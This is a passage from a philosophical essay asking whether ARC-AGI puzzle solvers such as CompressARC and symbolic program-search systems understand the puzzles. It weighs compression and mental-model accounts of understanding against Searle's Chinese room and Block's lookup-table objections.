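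Wilkenfeld's definition applies only to persons, and he relies on this restriction to answer a counterexample. If a proof contains a run of similar symbols, someone can shorten it by learning a rule for those symbols and memorising the rest, without understanding logic any better. Wilkenfeld admits that this is compression, but replies that people would hardly ever store a proof that way, though a computer might, and that his definition concerns the kinds of compression that people find usable.

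*Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) extends the account to AI systems. It points out that neural networks often work much better when their design makes them discard information, for example by treating an object and its mirror image alike. This is evidence that compression helps machines too. But Wilkenfeld's reply about the run of symbols depends on restricting the account to persons. Without that restriction, the account needs another way to distinguish compression that counts as understanding from compression that doesn't.

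### Case and Danger's claim for symbolic systems

Case and Danger apply the view to a machine without restriction. They describe an ARC puzzle as science in miniature, in which the solver observes data, forms a theory and applies it to a new case. AlexNot's theory is a program, as in Chaitin's picture, and anyone can read it and measure its length. A neural network may compress its data just as well, but it is much harder to say what description it has found. A symbolic system is therefore convenient to study for someone who believes that understanding is compression, because the supposed understanding is written out in full.

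In their scheme, compression works together with search and pattern-matching. They do not claim that compression is sufficient for intelligence, or propose that AI return to purely symbolic methods. One section of their paper is titled "Compression Is Not All You Need", and they add two further preferences for simplicity, one in language and one in perception. In the solvers described above, these would apply to the program language and the parser.

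AlexNot's 16 solved puzzles show that short programs, an evolutionary search and hand-written core knowledge can together solve some of ARC-AGI-2. They do not show how much of the success comes from compression, because the pattern-matchers that guide the search contain much of what two people know about puzzles.

### CompressARC

The solver CompressARC comes closer to testing compression by itself. Inspired by Hutter's prize, Liao and Gu (2025) asked in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* whether compression alone can produce intelligent behaviour. CompressARC is a neural network with 76,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour), while commercial language models have billions. It has no training before the test. For each puzzle, a new network starts from random values and trains only on that puzzle, with the answer removed.

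One approach is to take a puzzle with its test output left blank and look for the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, whatever it puts in the blank. Applying one rule to every grid takes fewer bits than making an exception for the test grid, so the shortest program should fill the blank with the correct answer.

Liao and Gu could not search through all programs, so they fixed most of the program in advance and left only some numbers open. The fixed part runs the network, which takes in a set of random numbers z and gives a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid. Training adjusts the network and the distribution of z to make this sum as small as possible:

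L = KL(N(μ, Σ) || N(0, I)) + cross-entropy

The first term measures how far the distribution of z, with mean μ and variance Σ, has moved from standard random noise. This is how much information z carries about the puzzle. The cross-entropy is the number of bits needed to correct the network's predictions for the known grids. The two terms correspond to L(M) and L(D|M) in the description-length formula. The blank grid adds nothing to the sum, so the network can fill it in any way. Because both terms change smoothly as the numbers change, CompressARC can improve them in small steps by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, instead of trying out separate programs. It takes 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes, on an ordinary graphics card. Its first answer is the grid the network produced most often during those steps.

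The sum that CompressARC minimises only approximates the length of a program. Liao and Gu's derivation also counts the bits needed to encode the network's parameters, but the working version leaves them out. The parameters could therefore store some information about the puzzle without adding to the sum. The results are evidence about this approximation to description length.

CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 34.75% of the training puzzles. That is well below the best scores, and FairlySymbolic solved 110 of the same evaluation puzzles while CompressARC solved 80. But a neural network that learns from a handful of grids would normally be expected to solve none. Liao and Gu also trained a standard image-processing network on only the demonstrations of each puzzle, and it solved 0.75%. ARC Prize gave CompressARC third place among the papers of 2025.

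What the network stores can be even stronger evidence than its score. In one puzzle, light-blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and the rule colours each box according to its position: red at the top, blue at the bottom, green on the right, yellow on the left, magenta in the middle and black in the corners. After 50 training steps the network's answer had the blue lines in the right places and little else. By step 350 the boxes on the four sides had their correct colours, and by step 1,500 the answer was almost always right. Liao and Gu then found that only four of z's 18 parts still carried information. These four held the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is much what a person would write down after solving the puzzle. In some repeated runs one of the four also stopped carrying information, and the network then usually failed to reach the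 correct answer.

This is good evidence that compression can pick out the content of a rule, at least in a puzzle that suits the network, but weaker evidence that it can do so unaided. Liao and Gu designed the network for ARC and used the training puzzles to guide the design. For example, the network treats all colours alike by default, as well as all rotations and reflections of a grid, so any departure from symmetry takes extra bits to encode in z. The standard image network had no such design, so the gap between 0.75% and 20% reflects the architecture as well as the compression. CompressARC also cannot count, rotate a shape or continue a pattern over a long distance, because its layers have no good way to represent these operations. In a puzzle that requires a pattern to be extended from the edge to the centre, it continues the pattern correctly for a few cells, and the rest of its output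 is guesswork.

CompressARC supports the claim that compression matters, but it doesn't support symbolic code in particular. It produces no readable list of rules, so Liao and Gu had to analyse its internal numbers to find out what it had learned.

Later work suggests that the approach can be improved. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports that a small network trained from scratch at test time scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. An earlier post on the same site, *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)*, bases the approach on minimum description length and predicts that solvers will improve if they compress more of the available data. Vakde's network learns from many puzzles together, including the solved training puzzles, which makes it a stronger solver than CompressARC but a less pure test of what compression can extract from one puzzle.

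### What the view commits its holders to

If understanding is compression, it comes in degrees, a consequence Wilkenfeld welcomes. His six-year-old daughter understands that he came home late because a meeting ran long, but his wife, who has sat through such meetings, understands it better because she can infer more from the same sentence. ARC's scoring gives no credit for a program that gets a few cells wrong, but on this view the solver has understood part of the puzzle, because the program and a short list of corrections are together still far shorter than the grids.

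Awareness is not part of the definition either. The definition depends on how long the stored description is and what the system can generate from it, and an outside observer can establish both. Someone who holds this view can accept that people usually feel something when they understand, but has to treat the feeling as something that accompanies understanding and is not part of it.

On this view, any machine that compresses well enough understands something, which is the view's hardest consequence to accept. Few people would say that a zip program understands the text it compresses. Limiting the account to persons, as Wilkenfeld does, avoids this result, but then the account doesn't cover AlexNot. Without the limit, it also covers CompressARC, whose 76,000 numbers would have contained a little understanding of the puzzle with the coloured boxes while it worked on that puzzle. That understanding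 would have lasted until a new network started from random values on the next puzzle.

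## The view that understanding is a model of how the subject hangs together

Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding and compression are closely linked but not the same. They contrast a stenographer, who could shorten Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions by copying it into shorthand, with Kepler, who shortened it by finding three laws. Both compressed the data, but only Kepler came to understand the planets better. In Queloz and Beckmann's view, someone who understands a subject has a model of how its parts depend on one another, and that model makes a short description possible. A short program for a puzzle would then be evidence, but not proof, that its finder understood the puzzle.

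### Grasping connections

Philosophers described understanding in similar terms before they brought compression into their debate. In *Understanding*, Grimm (2009) points out that a person can know a great deal about the New York subway, including its history and all its routes, without understanding the system. To understand it, she has to know how its parts work together.

In another of Grimm's examples, a woman's knee knocks a table in a coffee shop and her coffee spills. A man who hears this from a reliable witness knows that the knock caused the spill. But he may have no idea whether a harder knock would also have spilled the coffee, or whether it would have spilled with no knock at all. Grimm thinks that someone who can't answer such questions doesn't understand why the coffee spilled. He compares grasping a connection to working a lever. In his view, a person grasps how a system works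 if she can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others.

Other philosophers stress different abilities. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, whom Grimm cites, connect understanding a theory with being able to apply it, and Alison Hills includes being able to explain. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding why something is true means seeing how one's belief in it fits with one's other beliefs. Discussing his view, DePaul and Grimm add that a person can see such a connection only if it exists.

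They also disagree about whether someone can gain understanding by luck, which matters for solvers that find programs by random variation. Suppose someone reads a history of the Comanches that was made up as a joke but happens to be entirely true. Kvanvig would say that the reader can understand why the Comanches dominated the southern plains, even though she doesn't know it. Duncan Pritchard replies that invented facts can't provide understanding, even if they turn out to be true. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, also argues that luck can spoil understanding as it spoils knowledge. An evolutionary search relies less on luck than the joker did, because it tests its random programs against the demonstrations and keeps the better ones.

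### What people use the concept for

Queloz and Beckmann start by asking why people have a concept of understanding. People rely on pilots, doctors and teachers, and need to know whose competence will hold up in unfamiliar conditions. Records of past performance are an imperfect guide because they take work to collect, are never complete, and come mostly from routine cases. Two students can both get perfect marks on an exam even if only one of them could solve a different kind of problem.

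Asking a few well-chosen questions is quicker. An examiner can ask a student to state the principle, say what would happen if one condition changed, or try an especially hard case. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the concept of understanding developed as a practical stand-in for a kind of competence that people can't easily observe directly. The concept helps people decide whom to trust and whom to learn from.

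On this account, understanding is a matter of how someone's mind is organised. It can make her competent, meaning able to do something well, but so can other things. Kepler was reliably good at predicting the planets' movements because he had a model of their orbits, while Achilles was reliably good at fighting mainly because he was strong and fast.

A solver's ARC score is a track record of this kind, and by itself it doesn't show whether the solver found the intended rules.

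### From prediction to compression

Queloz and Beckmann take the idea of a mental model from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described an inner representation whose parts are related in the same way as the parts of the thing it represents. Such a model needn't be a set of statements, so a chess grandmaster's sense of a position counts even if the grandmaster can't put it into words.

Such a model leads to compression because it makes prediction possible. Suppose a weather station reports every hour whether it is raining or dry, which takes 24 symbols a day. If the sender and the receiver both know that a cold front brings six hours of rain, the sender can give just the hour when the rain starts and any departures from the pattern. The message is shorter because the receiver can predict most of the hourly reports. Queloz and Beckmann therefore call compression the "representational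 shadow" of understanding.

They express the aim of building a model in a variant of the description-length formula:

minimise L(D_future | M) + λ L(M)

Here M is the model, D_future is data the person has not yet seen, and λ is the weight given to simplicity. A physicist looking for a single law may set λ high, while an ethnographer studying one culture may set it low. People can't measure a model against data they don't have yet, so they minimise the same sum for past data and hope the result carries over. With past data and λ equal to 1, the formula is the ordinary minimum description length principle.

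In an ARC puzzle, the demonstrations are the past data and the test grid is the future data. A program that reproduces every demonstration and fails the test has reduced L(D_past | M) to zero, but not L(D_future | M). Many of FairlySymbolic's programs did this.

Queloz and Beckmann then define a cognitive system as understanding a domain if and only if it has a structure-sensitive mental model that helps to predict and compress data in that domain. Its understanding is deeper if the model is more compact, predicts new data more accurately and covers a wider range. Newton's understanding was deeper than Kepler's because his laws also accounted for moons, comets and falling objects on Earth. The definition doesn't require a feeling of insight.

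Since nobody can look directly at a mental model, they list five indicators that a person has one:

- She can explain the subject concisely from a few principles.
- She can predict new data accurately.
- She can solve difficult cases that she hasn't seen before.
- She can say what would happen if conditions were different.
- Her mistakes follow a pattern that reflects the limits of her model.

These indicators were designed with people in mind, and two of them are much easier for a program to satisfy. Anyone can alter a grid and run the program again, so it always gives some answer to a what-if question. Its mistakes also follow a pattern, because it applies the same rule every time. FairlySymbolic's line-drawing program, for example, failed because it kept following its rule. Queloz and Beckmann claim only that the indicators are hard to satisfy without a model "at least for human agents".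 For a program, correct answers on new and difficult grids are better evidence of understanding than merely giving an answer or making consistent mistakes.

### Elegant and opaque understanding

A model that only had to make good predictions could be extremely complicated. Queloz and Beckmann name three further pressures that keep human models simple. People have to be able to remember a model and work with it in their heads, demonstrate it quickly to others who are deciding whether to trust them, and teach it. Kepler's laws meet all three requirements, since a teacher can explain them in a single lesson.

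They call a simple model that predicts very well "elegant understanding". "Opaque understanding" predicts equally well, but the model is too complicated for anyone to communicate, as in large climate models and many neural networks. They expect opaque understanding wherever a system is rewarded only for accuracy, because such a system never has to explain its predictions.

Opaque understanding is still understanding by their definition, so a neural network that outputs ARC grids directly could understand a puzzle even if nobody could extract its rule. The short, readable program of a symbolic solver looks more like elegant understanding. But AlexNot's programs are readable because its designers built it to produce short programs from operations that they could read, not because it had to earn anyone's trust or teach anyone.

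### The structure of what?

To shorten Brahe's catalogue, the stenographer has to notice which terms recur. She could use the same shorthand on other texts with the same notation, but she couldn't use it to predict where Venus will be next week, because it is based on structure in the notation, not on the structure Kepler found in the planets' motion.

The zip program is a similar case. It looks for repeated strings and frequent symbols, which gives it a rudimentary basis for predicting what comes next. Queloz and Beckmann cite work by Delétang and colleagues, who turned an ordinary file compressor into a predictor and used it to generate data. The output was noisy because the compressor had learned patterns in the strings but nothing about what they represented.

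Queloz and Beckmann conclude that every successful compression reflects some sensitivity to structure. Asking whether a system compresses is therefore not very informative, and they instead ask, "The structure of what?"

Queloz and Beckmann's view leads to different judgements from the compression view, although the two may be hard to tell apart if every compressor has a model of something and therefore a little understanding. A shorthand catalogue and a set of planetary laws could shorten the same records by the same number of bits, so they would score the same on a measure of length alone. Queloz and Beckmann would say that only the laws show an understanding of planets. Wilkenfeld can also separate the two cases, but he does so by adding to compression the condition that the information be useful.

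It would be too simple to say that structure in the world counts and structure in the notation doesn't. Logicians normally use several connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that a single one is enough, the Sheffer stroke (↑), which can be read as "not both". "Not A" becomes A ↑ A, and "A or B" becomes:

(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)

The list of connectives is now as short as it can be, but ordinary statements are longer. "A if and only if B" takes 12 letters in the version that Queloz and Beckmann print, and even a more economical version takes six:

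(A ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B))

Reducing the logical connectives to one doesn't help with everyday reasoning, because the increase in L(D|M) cancels the reduction in L(M). For someone studying logic itself, however, it is a discovery that one connective can define all the others. Whether a compression shows understanding therefore depends on the subject and on what the person wants to do with it. Designers of program languages face the same trade-off, since a language with very few primitives is simple to describe but needs longer programs.

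### Objects and colour codes

The digits that encode the colours of an ARC grid are also a notation, so a solver can find a pattern in them that has nothing to do with the picture. In one constructed example, each input shows two squares of different sizes on a black background (0), and the output is a single cell with the colour of the larger square.

| Grid | Larger square | Smaller square | Correct output | Program 1: colour of the largest object | Program 2: highest digit in the grid |
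|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | light blue (8) | red (2) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Demonstration | yellow (4) | blue (1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Test | green (3) | orange (7) | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Both programs reproduce the demonstrations. "Highest digit" is probably shorter if the parser counts towards the length, because it doesn't need to find objects. Giving more weight to simplicity would then favour the wrong program.

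Changing which digit stands for which colour can distinguish the programs without the test grid. Suppose yellow becomes 1 and blue becomes 4 throughout the puzzle. The picture in the second demonstration looks the same. "Colour of the largest object" now returns 1, which still means yellow, but "highest digit" returns 4, which now means blue. The second program had captured a relation between the digits, much as the stenographer had captured patterns in the notation. Language models sometimes give rules that depend on the digits too. CompressARC is partly protected against this because its network treats all colours alike by default.

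### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence that two systems can produce the same output in very different ways. The experiments used small neural networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image.

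Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations. Users chose the ones they liked from 15 pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that produced them. One line of breeding led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the network that produced the skull in a standard layered form without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layered form, starting from random weights (the adjustable strengths of its connections), to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures were effectively identical.

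Each neuron's activity across all the pixels can be drawn as a picture, and Kumar and colleagues used these pictures to see how each network built up the image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's pictures were a patchwork, and their left and right halves did not match until the final layer.

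Kumar and colleagues saw the effect of this difference when they changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that made no visual sense. They picked examples that showed each network at its best and published all the others. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple.

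The trained network might have had an equally good organisation that was hard to see because it was spread across many neurons. To check, Kumar and colleagues used a statistical method to examine combinations of neurons, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the bred one still changed in meaningful ways.

They argue that good organisation is also different from compression. The smallest possible network for one skull might have no separate control for the mouth, because a single still picture doesn't require the mouth to move. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, suggest that the two are nevertheless connected. They trained a network with a reward for internal activity that a second network could compress. It drew nearly the same butterfly as an ordinary network but had a more regular internal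 structure. On a task in modular arithmetic, the same method reached at least 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual training steps. The organisation may have improved because they compressed the network's own activity.

The skull experiment is limited because each network drew only one picture, and people had bred the well-organised networks by choosing images they liked, so people were likely to find their variations meaningful too. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, replaced the human judge with a vision-language model. They changed each non-zero weight slightly and used the model to check whether the picture still showed a skull. Gradient descent could produce networks that did fairly well, but only with particular wiring and a suitable number of layers. The test is imperfect because a weight with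 no effect on the picture would also pass.

Identical output doesn't establish identical structure in ARC either, although none of these networks was a symbolic system or solved a puzzle. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* makes the general point that two representations can match on all observed data and still give different predictions about what happens when someone intervenes. For example, the two programs in the constructed puzzle produce the same output on both demonstrations but different outputs once the colour codes change. A person can find such differences between symbolic programs by reading the code, whereas Kumar and colleagues had to examine their networks neuron by neuron.

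### Who decides which structure counts

We can test whether a model of the planets has captured the right structure by checking whether Venus appears where the model predicts. Grimm draws a related distinction between subjective and objective understanding, using the example of a shaman who watches the coffee spill and believes that he caused it by willing it. The belief fits everything else he thinks, and he can even say what would have happened if he hadn't willed it. Grimm allows that the shaman has subjective understanding, which requires a story that fits one's other beliefs. Objective understanding also requires the story to be more or less correct. In the later *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, Grimm (2014) argues that what people primarily understand is the actual causal relationships in the world, or more broadly its relationships of possibility and necessity.

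A solver that fits every demonstration with an unintended rule resembles the shaman, but it is harder to say why its rule is wrong. No law of nature connects the input of an ARC puzzle to its output. The larger square determines the colour only because the puzzle's author decided it should.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe the same difficulty for neural networks. Between −1 and 1, the V-shaped function y = |x| is identical to part of a repeating triangle wave. A network could be well organised around either function, and the data would not favour either. They suggest that the best organisation may be "latent in an experimenter's intent", or that there may be no single best one.

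In their experiments, a symmetric structure was an advantage only for changes that preserved the symmetry. They built a network by hand so that one symmetric mechanism produced both halves of the V, and compared it with networks that had learned the same curve by gradient descent. They then repeatedly retrained each network on the right half only, flattening the V in small steps and then steepening it again. The hand-built network kept the left half intact much better than the others did. But when they retrained it towards a saw-tooth wave, which doesn't share the symmetry, it forgot more than the others.

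Queloz and Beckmann would answer that the subject and the task determine which structure counts, as they do for the Sheffer stroke. In an ARC puzzle, the task is to produce the test grid, and this is often, but not always, enough to rule out a bad program. In the puzzle that BEN sometimes got wrong, size and vertical position coincided in every demonstration. Both properties belong to the picture, so changing the colour codes would not separate them. The test grid did, but only because its author had put the largest object somewhere else. If the coincidence had continued, a program that used size and one that used vertical position would both have been right about every grid, and any argument that only one of them captured the puzzle's structure would have depended on grids outside the puzzle.

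Defenders of the view can reply that the author's choice is not arbitrary. Because the puzzles rest on core knowledge, other people usually find the intended rule too. This reply fits Queloz and Beckmann's account of what the concept of understanding is for. Someone deciding whether to trust a solver cares about the new grids people are likely to give it, and people are more likely to move or recolour an object than to preserve an accidental match between size and height.

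The reply works for ARC because the test is supposed to measure concepts that humans share. Its drawback is that a system could find a real regularity in the grids and still not count as understanding them, because people would have noticed a different one. Anyone applying the view to a solver must first say which changes to a grid leave the rule the same. Two people who answer differently could watch the same program produce the same outputs and disagree about whether it had captured the puzzle's structure.

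## The view that the program fits and the machine understands nothing

Some critics think a symbolic solver could find the intended rule for every ARC puzzle and still understand none of them. They give three arguments: that the solver's symbols mean nothing to it, that a mechanical search can reach right answers without intelligence, and that the solver's concepts are too narrow to count as understanding. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

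### Symbols without meaning

Suppose the rule of a puzzle is to colour every cell inside a closed loop yellow. The solver needs a primitive for "inside", and a simple one works by marking cells. It marks a black cell, then every black cell directly next to a marked one, until there are none left to mark. If the marks never reach the edge of the grid, the first cell was inside a loop. A programmer could rename the primitive "g17" and the solver would produce the same grids, because the procedure never uses the word "inside".

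In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer never understands anything merely by running a program. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention this.

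Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back for the ones he receives, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are a story and some questions, and the ones he hands back are the answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the story either. It has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their form) but no semantics (what the symbols are about).

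Searle says the same argument applies to any program, including Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which moved blocks in a simulated world. In a version for ARC, he would receive rows of digits and English instructions for marking some of them and changing others. He would hand back correct grids without knowing that the digits stood for colours or that the rows formed a picture.

Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English well, French less well and German even less. But he says adding machines and Schank's program understand nothing, so he would not grant a zip program even the little understanding that the compression view allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his wider target as functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their causal role, not by what they are made of. The compression view and the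 mental-model view both define understanding by what a stored description or model lets its owner do. If Searle is right, a machine could meet either definition without understanding anything.

Researchers at Berkeley gave Searle what he calls the systems reply. They said that the man in the room is only one component, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, understands Chinese. In FairlySymbolic, the man corresponds to the processor that executes the instructions, and nobody thinks the processor understands the puzzle. The claim would be that the parser, the program and the projector understand it as a system.

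Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders say that his head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replies that the second system would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that by this reasoning his stomach might understand things too, since it can also be described as processing information.

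The memorising answer shows only that Searle himself wouldn't understand Chinese, which defenders of the systems reply never disputed. But he is right that the reply gives no positive reason to think the system does understand. That reason has to come from a theory of understanding. For example, a defender of the compression view could say that a puzzle solver stores a short description from which it can work out something new, and a stomach doesn't.

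### Grounding in a world of grids

The robot reply, which Searle attributes to researchers at Yale, is that the symbols would have the missing meaning if the computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols depended on what the robot saw and did. Searle first points out that anyone who makes this reply has accepted his main claim, that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot, in the computer's place. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others move the arms, but he doesn't know that, and he understands no more than before.

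ARC-AGI-3 offers a limited counterpart to the robot, because its players have to act. *Schema* (2026) applies program induction to the benchmark's 25 public games. A player can connect a symbol for "wall" with a piece stopping there, and a symbol for "inside" with a piece being unable to get out. Searle could repeat his argument, since the player only receives digits and sends back codes for actions.

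But his argument is weaker for grids than for restaurants. The word "hamburger" refers to something outside the room that the man has no contact with. In an ARC puzzle, "inside" refers to an arrangement of cells, all of which are in the input. The marking procedure responds to that arrangement in any grid with a closed loop. If grounding a symbol means linking it reliably to what it stands for, then "g17" is grounded. Someone who carried out the procedure on squared paper would probably soon see what it was for, but could never learn what a hamburger is by copying Chinese characters.

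Searle could say that this person would be supplying the meaning himself, and that the machine's symbols have meaning only for the programmer. That is a fair answer if understanding requires the symbol to mean something to the solver, since a reliable link doesn't establish that. People also know more about "inside" than which cells a loop encloses. They know that a marble in a box moves when the box moves. A solver grounded only in static grids would have only the part of the concept that the puzzle uses.

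A better score can't refute Searle's argument, because he already assumes that the machine's answers are perfect. When ARC Prize (2025) released ARC-AGI-2, it reported that the leading AI systems struggled with puzzles in which a shape works as a symbol. The systems noticed symmetries and connections, but "failed to assign semantic significance to the symbols themselves". GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8%, so little of that weakness remains. But ARC Prize was describing a missing ability, and by Searle's standard, treating a shape as standing for a colour is only following one more formal rule.

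He admits that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would find it irresistible to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we should stop doing so once we learn that a formal program accounts for its behaviour. We know this about a symbolic solver from the outset, because anyone can read its code.

### Right answers from a stupid process

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), another philosopher, Ned Block, gives an argument that doesn't depend on what symbols mean. He imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and a machine that stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. The machine can hold a sensible conversation on any subject, but Block says it has "the intelligence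 of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

A similar table could solve ARC. A full-size grid has 900 cells, each in one of ten colours, so there are 10^900 possible grids. A puzzle with three demonstrations and one test input contains seven grids besides the answer, which allows about 10^6300 combinations at that size. A table with the correct answer to every genuine puzzle among them would score 100% without finding a rule. Block estimates that his own machine might need 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Nobody could build either table, but Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence and one conceivable counterexample would refute it.

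*Behaviorism and psychologism*, an article against Block, argues that the lack of intelligence in Block's lookup-table machine lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner process. This is harder to defend for puzzles, where the table only outputs correct grids.

A better reply is that a short program can't be a lookup table. There are 10^100 possible 10-by-10 grids, and a table for a single rule would need an entry for each. A 60-bit program is far too short to hold that table, yet it can apply the rule to every grid. This assumes that the program language doesn't already contain the answers, which depends on the primitives its designer chose.

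The solver also does better than the table on Block's own test. If his machine makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it and put it on the list. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But nobody had written FairlySymbolic's program for sliding coloured dots against a grey bar before the search assembled it. Block says that if people build a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own. It is unclear whether varying programs at random and keeping the better ones counts as such a mechanism.

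A program too short to be a lookup table can still work by some other stupid process. Dowe and Hernandez Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, describe a 2003 program that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests with about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. Its makers had noticed that most of the questions came in a small number of formats, such as filling in missing letters, and wrote the program around those formats. They call it elementary and don't claim that it was intelligent. An important difference is that the makers of an ARC solver can't write a separate method for each hidden puzzle, so the solver has to assemble one from the demonstrations.

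### How cheap the search has to be

Chollet's objection that unlimited brute force could solve any task without intelligence follows from the definition of intelligence he proposed in 2019. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) summarises that definition as how efficiently a system turns its priors (the knowledge built into it) and its experience into skill at tasks largely outside that experience. Two systems with the same score can therefore differ greatly in intelligence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC solvers, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than 1,000.

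ARC Prize began publishing costs beside scores in March 2025. An early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at about $200 per puzzle. ARC Prize reports a cost of $17 per puzzle for its human test-takers, but that includes the fee for showing up, and it thinks $2 to $5 is closer to the true cost.

Guided program search can still take a lot of compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle, then another 3,000 that revised the 12 most promising. These roughly 8,000 candidates were far fewer than the 2.9 million chains of three operations available to the 2020 contest winner, and he solved about half of a sample of public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. But Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy and abstraction in AI, wrote in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that it wasn't clear to her that the method did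 any abstraction.

AlexNot's search is guided and cheap, so it would be unfair to call it unlimited. ARC Prize's human panel cost nearly half a million times as much per puzzle, although its average member solved 60% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and AlexNot solved 13%. Neural solvers can also be small. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) lists one, TRM, that reaches about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters.

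But Chollet's definition is about priors and experience, which the dollar cost per puzzle doesn't measure. AlexNot's search is cheap partly because its hand-written pattern-matchers direct it to promising programs, and those pattern-matchers are priors. ARC allows core knowledge, so AlexNot would fail Chollet's standard only to the extent that its priors also include what its makers know about ARC puzzles. Its running cost can't show how much they do. A cheap, guided search isn't brute force, but its designers may still have solved most of the problem in advance.

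Lenton and colleagues tested whether language models that write programs benefit from experience. They gave each model a stream of 200 puzzle instances drawn from 25 rules, with every rule returning several times on new grids. Each demonstration a model requested and each wrong answer it gave added to its penalty. One set-up saved any program that reproduced the demonstrations and ran it again when the same rule returned. Compared with starting from nothing, this reduced the penalty on new grids for the 25 familiar rules by 65% for one model and 81% for another. On 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules, the reductions were 3% and 5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The stored programs preserved skills but didn't make the models measurably better at acquiring new ones. Training the smaller model to imitate the larger one, however, reduced the penalty on the unfamiliar puzzles by 29%.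 FairlySymbolic keeps no store of programs and begins each puzzle with the same primitives.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, scoring its games by the number of actions penalises systems that blindly try many options. But the penalty applies only to options tried in the game itself. A player that has written a program to simulate the game can search millions of moves in the simulation without taking any action in the game.

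Efficiency also doesn't clearly separate intelligent from unintelligent search. Block considers a proposal, based on a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that an intelligent system must avert the exponential growth of search. He asks whether the system has to avoid that growth altogether or only postpone it until the task is done. If postponing it is enough, a well-compressed version of his conversation machine might qualify as intelligent. If it isn't, people might not qualify, since human thought may also work only because most tasks are short. This is a bigger problem for a yes-or-no definition than for Chollet, who treats intelligence as a matter of degree.

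*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, makes a different criticism. It warns that a measure tied so closely to one class of abstraction puzzle may capture aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. A system could then be efficient by ARC's standard and still slow to learn anything else.

Block's table could also produce a high score, so a higher score could answer Chollet's objection only if it were reported with how much computing the system used, how much its designers built in, and how many similar puzzles it had already seen.

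### Concepts that stretch

Suppose the loop in the earlier puzzle has a gap one cell wide. The marks spread through the gap to the edge of the grid, so the primitive finds nothing inside. A person would probably still see an inside and colour it. The designer could write another primitive that ignores small gaps, but would have to extend it again for a loop that the edge of the grid cuts off.

Odouard and Mitchell argue in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* that understanding a concept requires being able to use it in varied contexts. Their example is "barrier", which covers chain-link fences, high prices, entrance exams and import tariffs. Similarly, "on top" can describe one block resting on another or the most powerful person in a company. A primitive that compares the vertical positions of two objects captures the first meaning for blocks on a grid, but not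 the second.

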